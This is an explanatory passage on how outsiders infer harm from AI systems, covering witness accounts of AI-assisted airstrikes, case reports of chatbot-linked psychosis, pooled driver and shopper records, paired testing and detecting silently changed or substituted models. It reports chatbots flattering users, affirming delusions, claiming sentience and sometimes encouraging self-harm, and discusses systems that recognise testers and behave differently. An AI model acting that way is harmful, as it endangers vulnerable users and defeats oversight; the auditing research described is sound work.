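Interviewers then compare accounts given at different times. NPR's first report gave Barakat's age as 30, and NPR (2020), less than a year later, gave it as 36. By 2023 he was 39. The last two ages are consistent, so the first looks like a reporting error, and it has no bearing on the attack. Accounts of the men's work also differ. The relatives said the cousins ran a van service, while Barakat later said all three men were working at an olive press. These can both be true in a farming village, but an investigator should ask. The core of his story (the drive home, the hit on the van, the second strike on the men outside) stayed the same for years. Small inconsistencies are common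 even in truthful accounts, particularly after trauma or a head injury. A word-for-word identical story would be more suspicious because it might be rehearsed.

People are poor at spotting lies from manner alone. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research in 2006 and found that people correctly told truth from lies 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So it is better to look for details that a false account would probably lack and that someone can check. Barakat said that the men had pumpkin seeds and coffee in the van, which is vivid but easy to invent. He also said that he lost his hand while it was supporting his friend's head. The relative's video showed a severed hand beside the head of one of the bodies, a match that would be very hard to arrange afterwards.

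More witnesses help only if they have separate knowledge. Barakat's seven witnesses were able to say who the dead men were, but none of them is reported to have seen the strike. If a villager is four times as likely to report a helicopter when there was one as when there wasn't, reports from three villagers who each saw the sky independently give a combined likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, the ratio is still about 4.

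### Rumour, fear and motive

Honest witnesses can spread rumour. In a 2003 experiment, Fiona Gabbert and colleagues showed the two people in each pair different versions of a video, each containing details missing from the other. The participants believed they had seen the same video. Of those who discussed it with their partner, 71 per cent later reported at least one detail they could only have heard about. After an airstrike, neighbours talk for days before any outsider arrives. It helps to interview them separately and ask whether they saw each detail themselves.

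Fear can keep people quiet. A cousin of the men killed at Barisha would not give NPR his name. An employee may stay silent for fear of losing a job, and a patient for fear of losing insurance coverage. Fear can also distort what people say. Families who live under an armed group may not dare to tell a foreign reporter that a dead relative belonged to it, or to a rival. Documents such as the olive-press receipts are therefore valuable support for the relatives' accounts.

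Barakat wanted compensation, but this gave him only a weak motive to call himself a civilian, because he was unlikely to receive any. According to an advocacy group that NPR consulted, the United States had compensated fewer than five families in Syria in recent years.

Operators have motives too, and their reviews deserve the same scrutiny. The Pentagon questioned the truthfulness of NPR's sources partly because casualty numbers differed between reports, although some reports may have counted people hurt elsewhere in the raid. It also did not contact witnesses, which was not unusual. A crisis adviser at Amnesty International told The Intercept (2019) that his organisation had interviewed 150 people about US attacks in Somalia, and that none had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about the attacks. A review that never questions the witnesses could easily reach the same verdict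 whether they were lying or telling the truth, so a verdict of "not credible" is weak evidence that they lied.

### Blaming AI wrongly, and missing it

Witnesses can miss the role of AI, as Barakat did, or see one where there was none. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. According to Kraus, Maven played no part in it. As at Barisha, the military said there had been a secondary explosion, which it treated as a sign of weapons or explosives, and later admitted that this was wrong. A survivor of either strike could describe a sudden attack on harmless people in or around a vehicle. Such testimony is about equally likely with or without AI, so its likelihood ratio for AI involvement is close to 1, however truthful the witness is.

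News coverage makes people more likely to blame AI by mistake. Once they have read that an army uses AI to choose targets, or that an insurer uses it to deny claims, the software becomes an obvious explanation for anything cruel or stupid the organisation does. Asking witnesses why they think AI was involved helps separate evidence, such as an officer mentioning the computer, from answers like "everyone knows they use it", which mostly repeat the news.

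The operator may not be able to correct either mistake. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military accepted that it had killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence. That same month, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of that night's strikes. But when Airwars asked the military about the case for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that AI had played any part, and then that there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Al-Rawi's brother,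 who had to identify the remains, can testify to the death in detail, but he has no way to establish whether AI helped select the target.

### What a wound can prove

Doctors can check parts of a person's account by examining their body. The Istanbul Protocol has five grades for how well a physical finding fits the alleged cause.

- *Not consistent with*: the alleged cause could not have produced the finding.
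- *Consistent with*: it could have, but the finding is non-specific and has many other possible causes.
- *Highly consistent with*: it could have, and there are few other possible causes.
- *Typical of*: this kind of event usually produces such a finding, but other causes are possible.
- *Diagnostic of*: nothing else could have produced it.

The upper grades depend mostly on how well the doctor can exclude other explanations. In terms of likelihood ratios, a finding that is "consistent with" an account may be almost as probable if the account is false, while a "diagnostic" finding would be nearly impossible in that case. The grades describe how well an injury fits the account, so "highly consistent" does not mean that the account is, say, 90 per cent likely to be true. The doctor also has to weigh all the findings together, because several unremarkable injuries in a particular arrangement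 may be stronger evidence than any one of them.

According to the autopsy reports, the cousins at Barisha died of shrapnel wounds to the chest. Such wounds are consistent with an explosion but don't show who caused it. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon official who had investigated strikes in Syria for the United Nations, studied photographs of the metal fragments for NPR. He concluded that the damage could only have come from Hydra-70 rockets, a type that US military helicopters fire.

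Medical examination and weapons analysis can't establish much about what happened before the rocket exploded. Someone or something noticed the van, someone judged it hostile, and a crew fired. The same rocket bursting at the same spot would have caused the same injuries whether a soldier or an algorithm first noticed the van, so a better autopsy would not show which it was. Investigators have to look for that information in orders, video feeds and the memories of the people who made the decision.

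Medical evidence also cannot show why the 81-year-old woman's insurer stopped paying on day 17. An X-ray can show a new fracture typical of a fall, and her doctor can say that more rehabilitation would have made a fall less likely.

### Inferring cause in one patient

Unlike people affected by targeting software or insurers' models, chatbot users see the system's output and often still have a copy. Someone who blames a chatbot for a breakdown can therefore usually prove that they used it and what it wrote. The dispute is about how much, if at all, the chatbot contributed to the breakdown.

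Doctors have long faced a similar problem. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, they must judge whether the drug caused the illness. They rely mainly on four criteria.

1. Timing: the illness began after the exposure, within a plausible interval.
2. Other causes: no other disease, drug or event explains it.
3. Stopping: the patient improves when the exposure ends.
4. Restarting: the illness returns when the exposure resumes.

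Clinical pharmacologists often disagreed when they judged such cases informally, so Naranjo (1981) turned the criteria into a questionnaire of ten scored items. For example, a reaction that began after the drug was given adds 2 points, its return when the drug was restarted adds another 2, and a plausible alternative cause subtracts 1. A drug with a total of 9 or more is rated a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 a "probable" one, 1 to 4 a "possible" one, and 0 or less a "doubtful" one. The World Health Organization has a similar scale without the scores.

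Even for medicines, the top grade is rare. *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* applied both scales to 200 reports of suspected drug reactions. The scales agreed on 134 "probable" and 42 "possible" cases. For the other 24, one scale gave "probable" and the other "possible". No case reached "certain" or "definite". Doctors seldom give a patient a suspect drug again to test whether the reaction returns.

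### Delusions and chatbots

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first cases to appear in a medical journal. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using ChatGPT and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could never replace him, but over another sleepless night it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and assured her, "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. She recovered within a week, but three months later the delusions returned and she went back to hospital.

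The case appears to meet three of the four criteria, since the illness followed the exposure, went away and came back with renewed use. But Ms A was also taking methylphenidate, a prescription stimulant that can itself cause psychosis. Her doctors stopped it in hospital, and she resumed it before the relapse. The table applies Naranjo's questionnaire, which was not designed for chatbots, to both the chatbot and methylphenidate. The scoring is generous, and the table omits four items on which neither earns a point.

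| Question | Chatbot | Stimulant |
|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports exist? | 0 | +1 |
| Did the illness follow the exposure? | +2 | +2 |
| Did she improve after stopping? | +1 | +1 |
| Did it return after restarting? | +2 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | −1 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the illness? | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **6** |

The chatbot and the stimulant both score as "probable" causes of the same illness, with the stimulant slightly higher. Their effects are hard to separate because several things changed at once. In hospital she stopped taking the stimulant and also received antipsychotic medication. Before the relapse she had stopped the antipsychotic, gone back to the stimulant, lost sleep on a journey and resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. A stricter scorer would give no points for stopping or restarting, which would leave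 the chatbot with 2 points and the stimulant with 3, making both only "possible" causes.

The chat logs contain information that the scores miss. Pierre and colleagues read them and concluded that the chatbot had clearly helped the first delusions to form, unlike a television or radio that merely features in a patient's beliefs. They concede that the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which supports the view that its role was more coincidental than causal. An outside expert quoted by Live Science said that patients have long built delusions around the technology of the day, and that looking back at one case can establish only a correlation.

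Sleep loss is hard to interpret in these cases because it may be a separate cause of the illness or a way the chatbot contributed to it. Ms A spent 36 hours on call before the chatbot was involved, so that sleep loss is a rival explanation. She then spent another sleepless night talking to the chatbot, and if that night triggered her psychosis, the chatbot may have contributed by keeping her awake. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone. She recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it. She had delusions of grandeur, and the chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a family history of mood disorders and a probable viral infection, and she regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. She later became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder,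 which can begin without any chatbot use. Aquilina treats the chatbot as one of several risks that may have brought on or prolonged the illness.

Sometimes a chatbot contributes to a different harm from the one in the headline. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who took a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours over six nights. ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed". The doctors consider the drugs the more likely cause of his psychosis and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The evidence that it affected his treatment is stronger. In the transcript, it discouraged olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug in the emergency department. But he also declined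 olanzapine later, when his care plan restricted his use of chatbots, so he might have refused it anyway. Selective release is also a problem with users' records, since the patient chose which transcript to share, and the doctors note that he may have given the chatbot other instructions in a chat they did not see.

In another case, a man became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, a toxic salt, on what he understood to be advice from ChatGPT. PsyPost reports that his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and that he recovered after he stopped taking it. Few doctors would doubt that bromide poisoned him, but his doctors never saw his conversations, so the link between the chatbot and the bromide depends on his word. Ms A's doctors, by contrast, could read what the chatbot wrote but could not measure its effect on her.

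A Danish case has fewer other possible causes than any of these. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, became manic over eight weeks of intense conversations with ChatGPT. He believed that he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. His smartwatch showed that he had generally slept about eight hours a night. He mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department before he read about similar cases abroad and contacted a journalist months later, which is evidence that the press did not give him the idea of blaming the chatbot. His psychiatrists, who read the full chat log, agree with him that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT.

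That is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. He was under severe stress, with a thesis to finish and both parents newly ill, and many people have their first manic episode in their twenties. He also kept writing to ChatGPT on the ward while his symptoms seemed to ease, the opposite of what the stopping criterion would predict, although he later said that he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out. Coincidences are also bound to be common. If about 25 people in 100,000 develop a first psychosis each year, a rough figure from international research, 800 million users would include about 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect.

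### Which came first

Psychiatrists' most serious objection is that emerging psychosis may lead people to use chatbots heavily, rather than heavy use causing psychosis. A person who is becoming psychotic often sleeps badly, withdraws from friends and searches for hidden meanings, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Treuer and Incze (2026) raise this possibility in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, though they also propose that heavy chatbot use can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. There is some evidence of the same pattern in milder conditions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

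In a single case, it can be clear whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His heavy use of a chatbot, alone in the evenings, began only after his diagnosis and several weeks of treatment, so it cannot have started the illness, though it may have made the illness harder to treat. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a similar case, a 41-year-old man who used AI often at work but had already had psychosis from steroids and cannabis.

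The start of the illness is usually harder to date. A log can show who introduced an idea, and in Ms A's case she did. She asked about her brother, pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". This suggests that her thinking was already unusual. The chatbot may still have contributed, because a passing hope can become a delusion when something keeps agreeing with it. Early symptoms can also lead to more use, which can then worsen the symptoms. To tell whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first, a doctor needs evidence from before the first message, such as the recollections of family and colleagues, sleep data or earlier medical notes.

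Doctors can find such evidence only if they ask. Danish researchers searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found 181 notes on 126 patients. According to PsyPost, two of the researchers read every note independently and agreed on 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. Doctors are more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble, so 38 in 126 is not the rate of harm among patients who use chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such entries have increased over time, which could reflect more harm, more use or more doctors asking.

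### Suicidal crises

After a suicide, investigators can't apply two of the four criteria because they can't stop or restart the exposure. They also can't ask the person what they were thinking. They can still examine the timing, other possible causes and the text of the conversations. Relatives can describe what else was going wrong, but grief makes people search for an explanation, and a disturbing chat log is an obvious candidate.

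Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, collected 71 news articles about 36 cases of alleged psychiatric harm. Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 reported a death by suicide. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical documents were the main evidence in only one. Journalists therefore often knew what the chatbot wrote but rarely had a clinical assessment of the user. These counts can't be used to estimate how often chatbot use ends in a crisis, because news outlets are far more likely to cover a death than less severe harm.

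Living users can at least describe what happened to them. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited in the review of adolescent mental health, 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0 per cent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These answers have the usual weaknesses of testimony. "Encouraged" might mean that a chatbot urged a teenager to self-harm, failed to object, or replied sympathetically to someone who was already thinking about it. Researchers cannot tell which without the conversations, which is one reason some have begun asking users to donate their chat logs.

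## Pooled user records and tests from outside

One user's record can show how a system treated that person, but not whether it treats other people the same way. When many users pool their records, they can compare how the system treated people in the same situation and calculate figures that the operator never published. Outsiders can also pose as users and send the system inputs they choose.

### Uber drivers request their data

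Before 2023, Uber's drivers in the UK knew that the company kept 25 per cent of each fare. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023, and later in the rest of the country. Its software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Drivers no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

But Uber still had the fares on file, and data protection law in the UK and the EU entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this right to audit the company. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that files data requests for gig workers, and 258 drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips. Each response to a request typically contained 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the researchers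 matched fares to payments by timestamp.

Uber had said that its share remained stable. The mean did stay at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29. This can happen if, for example, Uber keeps 16, 29 and 30 per cent from three drivers. Averaging the percentages also understates Uber's share of the total money, because it took a larger share of expensive trips. If it keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £50 fare, its average share is 25 per cent, but it keeps £21 of £60, or 35 per cent.

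Drivers' average inflation-adjusted hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

The UK has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 in the study volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for them. Comparing the same 114 people before and after dynamic pricing removes fixed differences between drivers, but those whose pay had fallen had more reason to volunteer. Drivers also told the researchers that Uber had recruited many new drivers, which would lengthen waits and lower pay even under the old pricing. Binns and colleagues therefore attribute the new variation in Uber's share to dynamic pricing, but they don't attribute the fall in pay to it.

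The operator also decides what the files contain. In February 2022 the field that had held the passenger's fare began to show something else, so fares are missing for the year just before dynamic pricing began. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) pooled records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, but Uber does not publish when it changed its pricing in each region, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder. Legal access to the files may also become more limited, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse people who abuse access requests for purposes other than protecting their data.

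### Shopping at the same moment

In *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the think tank Groundwork Collaborative describes a test it ran with Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. In September 2025, volunteers on video calls opened the same shop on Instacart at the same time and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying.

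This design rules out several innocent explanations. Everyone checked prices at the same time, so a price change during the day could not explain a difference. They chose to collect their orders, so delivery costs could not explain it either. One group sat together in a conference room in Washington, and its results looked the same as the other groups', which ruled out location.

About 74 per cent of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway had five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7 per cent on average. Most shoppers fell into groups whose members all saw the same set of prices, which is hard to explain as a glitch. A person shopping alone would have seen only one price for the eggs and had no reason to question it.

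Only 193 of the 437 participants sent in usable screenshots. The missing screenshots matter less than they would in a survey, because two valid screenshots from the same moment are enough to prove that two people saw different prices. They are a bigger problem for estimating proportions, such as how many shoppers got the cheapest basket.

Instacart said it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender or income. That fits Instacart's account, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect. Their estimate that the differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year is weaker, because it takes 7 per cent of a year's grocery spending, and a family whose prices vary at random will sometimes get the lower ones.

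The screenshots do not show what software set the prices. The evidence that AI was involved is Instacart's own advertising for Eversight, a company it bought in 2022 whose technology runs pricing experiments. Fortune (2025) reported that on 22 December Instacart said it was ending the programme. Nobody can now repeat the test, so the screenshots are the main outside evidence of how the programme worked.

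### Donated conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), a Stanford-led study, uses chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers found participants through a survey, a support group and journalists. They could look for patterns across 391,562 messages, whereas a clinical case report follows one patient.

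The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "chatbot claims to be sentient". Google's Gemini then applied the codes to every message. In a check of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time. Agreement was much lower for some codes, and barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

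Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 per cent of their messages. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. The paper gives two different figures, 17 and 33 per cent, for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest. The flirtation may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both flirted and talked more.

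These percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so every remaining log showed some. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who were unharmed. To estimate a rate, outsiders would need something like the random sample of conversations that a court ordered OpenAI to produce.

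### Collecting reports all the time

Studies like these take months to organise and usually begin after somebody suspects a problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent alternative, first proposed in 2025. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience at any time. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on any that were strong enough. The administrator could be the operator, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

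One precedent for pooling user records is VAERS, the US system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. A single report of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccination proves little, but analysis of many reports helped show that the added risk fell mainly on younger men.

Social media sometimes pools users' experiences by accident. In April 2025 users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots, but an AI note-taker that gets patients' medication schedules wrong, another of the paper's examples, would probably never go viral.

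The hardest design problem is that some groups may report harm more often than others. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects 100 younger and 100 older applicants. If 20 per cent of the younger ones report it and 5 per cent of the older ones do, the administrator receives 20 reports and 5, and the model appears to wrongly reject four times as many younger applicants. One remedy is to assume a limit on how far reporting rates can differ. If no group is more than twice as likely to report as another, a fourfold gap in reports still implies at least a twofold gap in harm. In this example, that conclusion would be wrong because the younger applicants were four times as likely to report.

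Health officials know roughly how many vaccine doses people have received, so they can estimate how often problems are reported to VAERS. The operator of an AI system usually keeps the equivalent figure to itself. People may not know that AI was involved or that they can report a problem, and organised campaigns can flood a reporting system with complaints. Funding is also a problem, and UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check their pay, no longer exists.

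### Testing a system directly

Anyone who can use a system can test it without waiting for reports. In a *paired test*, the tester sends two inputs that differ in only one feature. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported using this method to test employers in Boston and Chicago, sending them about 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names got a callback about 9.7 per cent of the time, and those with typically black names about 6.5 per cent.

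Suppose a tester sends a loan website 200 pairs of applications that differ only in age. Both applicants get the same answer in 180 pairs. The website refuses only the older applicant in 17 pairs and only the younger in 3. If age made no difference, those 20 pairs would split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 390 tries. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so a tester also has to repeat each input to learn how much the answers vary by chance. A paired test can also miss indirect discrimination. For example, swapping the names on two applications won't show whether a model penalises certain postcodes.

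Some systems respond to what a user has done before, so testers build up a history with automated accounts. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 of them on TikTok. One lingered on sad videos, and soon 93 per cent of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot. That is a fair reason not to use the figure as an estimate of what users see, but the test did show what the system could recommend to someone who kept watching sad videos.

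### What a clean result proves

If a tester runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be above zero, but the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it is below about 0.3 per cent. With a failure rate of p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 1,000 tests, 3/n is 0.3 per cent, and at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than about 5 per cent.

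Passing 1,000 random tests may not be very reassuring, because a failure that affects one conversation in 10,000 would go undetected about 90 per cent of the time. That failure would still happen 10,000 times in 100 million conversations. Ruling out a rate that low takes about 30,000 clean tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If 1,000 prompts are 20 scenarios with 50 rewordings each, and the rewordings nearly always succeed or fail together, the tester has closer to 20 tests and can only show that the rate is below about 14 per cent. The tests must also resemble real use. In the donated chat logs, chatbots claimed to be sentient more often in longer conversations, so asking a fresh chatbot single questions would probably understate the problem.

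### When the operator recognises the tester

The rule of three also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars broke this assumption by recognising official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then switching the full pollution controls on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have produced more clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

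Online services can identify individual testers. In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to spot officials who were trying to catch the company operating without permission. Uber's app showed them cars that did not exist, so they could not book a ride and collect evidence.

An AI company could watch for test prompts, or for accounts that belong to known researchers. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and varied, realistic wording. They can also compare their results with records that users donated. If users' logs contain a failure that thousands of tests never produced, either the tests were unrealistic or the system treated the tests differently.

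### Explanations that hide the reason

Operators often give reasons for a decision, as the insurer did in its letter about the 81-year-old woman. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved that a single explanation of this kind cannot show whether an operator is honest. They compare the operator to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but invents another reason. Their proof separates the facts about a person that are legitimate to use from those the operator wants to hide using.

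1. The operator makes its real decision using all the facts.
2. It builds a second model that uses only legitimate facts and gives the same answer for this person.
3. It explains the second model's decision.

Step 2 is always possible because the second model has to match only one answer. If the person checks the explanation against their own case, it will fit.

The lie can be detected, because there must be two possible applicants with the same legitimate facts and different outcomes, and a paired test can find them. But such pairs may be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records, then swapped sensitive facts between applicants. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status all together changed 4.25 per cent of decisions. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent. By the rule of three, a tester would need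 about 70 pairs in the first case, and about 1,100 in the second, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one changed decision. An operator can block an account that sends that many. The proof shows only that one explanation is weak evidence of an operator's honesty, not that any operator lies.

### Models that change without notice

A test result applies to the version the tester used. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 language-model services hourly for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or piece of a word), along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so they looked for jumps far outside the usual range.

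They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. OpenAI's 19 services showed none. They name four providers that were asked about earlier suspected changes, of which two did not reply and two would not give details. Without confirmation from the provider, outsiders cannot tell a new model from new hardware or a new hidden instruction.

Only 23 per cent of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text. It looks for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. At its least random setting, a model normally starts its answer the same way every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so if a prompt that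 used to produce both tokens now produces only one, the model may have changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 131 services, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods.

The operator can also miss changes. According to the same paper, faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

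### Which model is answering?

Companies and researchers often reach a model through a reseller, which could save money by passing some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The researchers treat a fingerprint match as evidence of a model's identity, but not proof. Their results can't be used to judge the official services, which served as the standard.

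*KBF* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on the limits of what each model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions its developers tried and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 16 clean checks are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17 per cent. The method needs the official service for comparison, so it cannot show whether that service runs the model it advertises.

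Honest providers complicate these tests by using different settings, which change the text a model produces. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish the effects of settings from those of substituting another model. It uses a copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer would be from that model. It then adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, as a change in settings would, and counts the answers that remain very surprising, as answers from a substitute model should.

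With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 simulated scenarios. Similar models were harder to distinguish. In one scenario where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it. In another, the test detected the substitution 33 per cent of the time and raised false alarms in at most 3.5 per cent of audits of any honest service, a likelihood ratio of about 9. If one provider in 20 cheats this way, a positive result raises the probability of cheating from 5 per cent to about 33 per cent, which justifies more tests but not an accusation. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

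### Systems that outsiders cannot reach

None of these methods helps much when outsiders cannot query a system and the people it affects never see its output. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed by a US airstrike in Iraq, cannot send test images to Maven, and there are no user records to pool. European data protection law does not give them access to the US military's files.

People can sometimes get records from back-office systems that they cannot test. The 81-year-old woman's daughter cannot test the insurer's model, because only its staff can enter cases. But US health privacy law gives patients and their legal representatives a right to the records an insurer uses to make decisions about the patient. If the insurer includes the prediction in those records, 200 families could pool what they receive and count how often payment stopped on the predicted day. If it leaves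 the prediction out, they will know only when each patient lost coverage and what happened next.

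## Inference from population statistics

Outsiders who can neither test a system nor see its output can sometimes still count the deaths, injuries or refusals among the people it affects. If the count changes after deployment, the system may be the reason. This comparison does not require the operator's logs, but other things usually change at the same time, and most of the effort goes into separating their effects from the system's.

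### Project Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) makes such a comparison for Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-detection programme. The start date is December 2017, when, according to Katrina Manson, Maven's software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. By then the United States had been fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab with raids and drone strikes for over a decade. Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia go back to 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after.

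Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the article and gives the figures. The last row of the table shows deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |
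| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |

Deaths more than tripled, but the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 correspond to the higher average number of deaths per strike.

Luck could explain the rise in risk per strike. A risk of 1 in 7 over 64 strikes is about 9 cases, and 1 in 5 over 153 strikes is about 31. If the risk had stayed the same, the two rates would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The increase in the number of strikes, from 64 to 153, is much too large to be luck.

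### What else changed

In March 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived, President Trump approved looser rules for strikes in southern Somalia. Commanders had needed "near certainty" that a strike would not hurt civilians, but according to Good Morning America, they now needed only "reasonable certainty". Shah explained in *The Presidential Policy Guidance and Somalia* that commanders could now strike people merely because they seemed to be al-Shabaab fighters, and could accept some civilian deaths as necessary and proportionate. Semafor adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes.

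The strict rules covered about 16 of the 24 months before Maven and none of the 24 months after. Suppose the military carried out one strike a month under the strict rules and four a month under the loose ones. There would be 48 strikes before Maven (16 × 1 + 8 × 4) and 96 after (24 × 4), so strikes would double even if the software had no effect.

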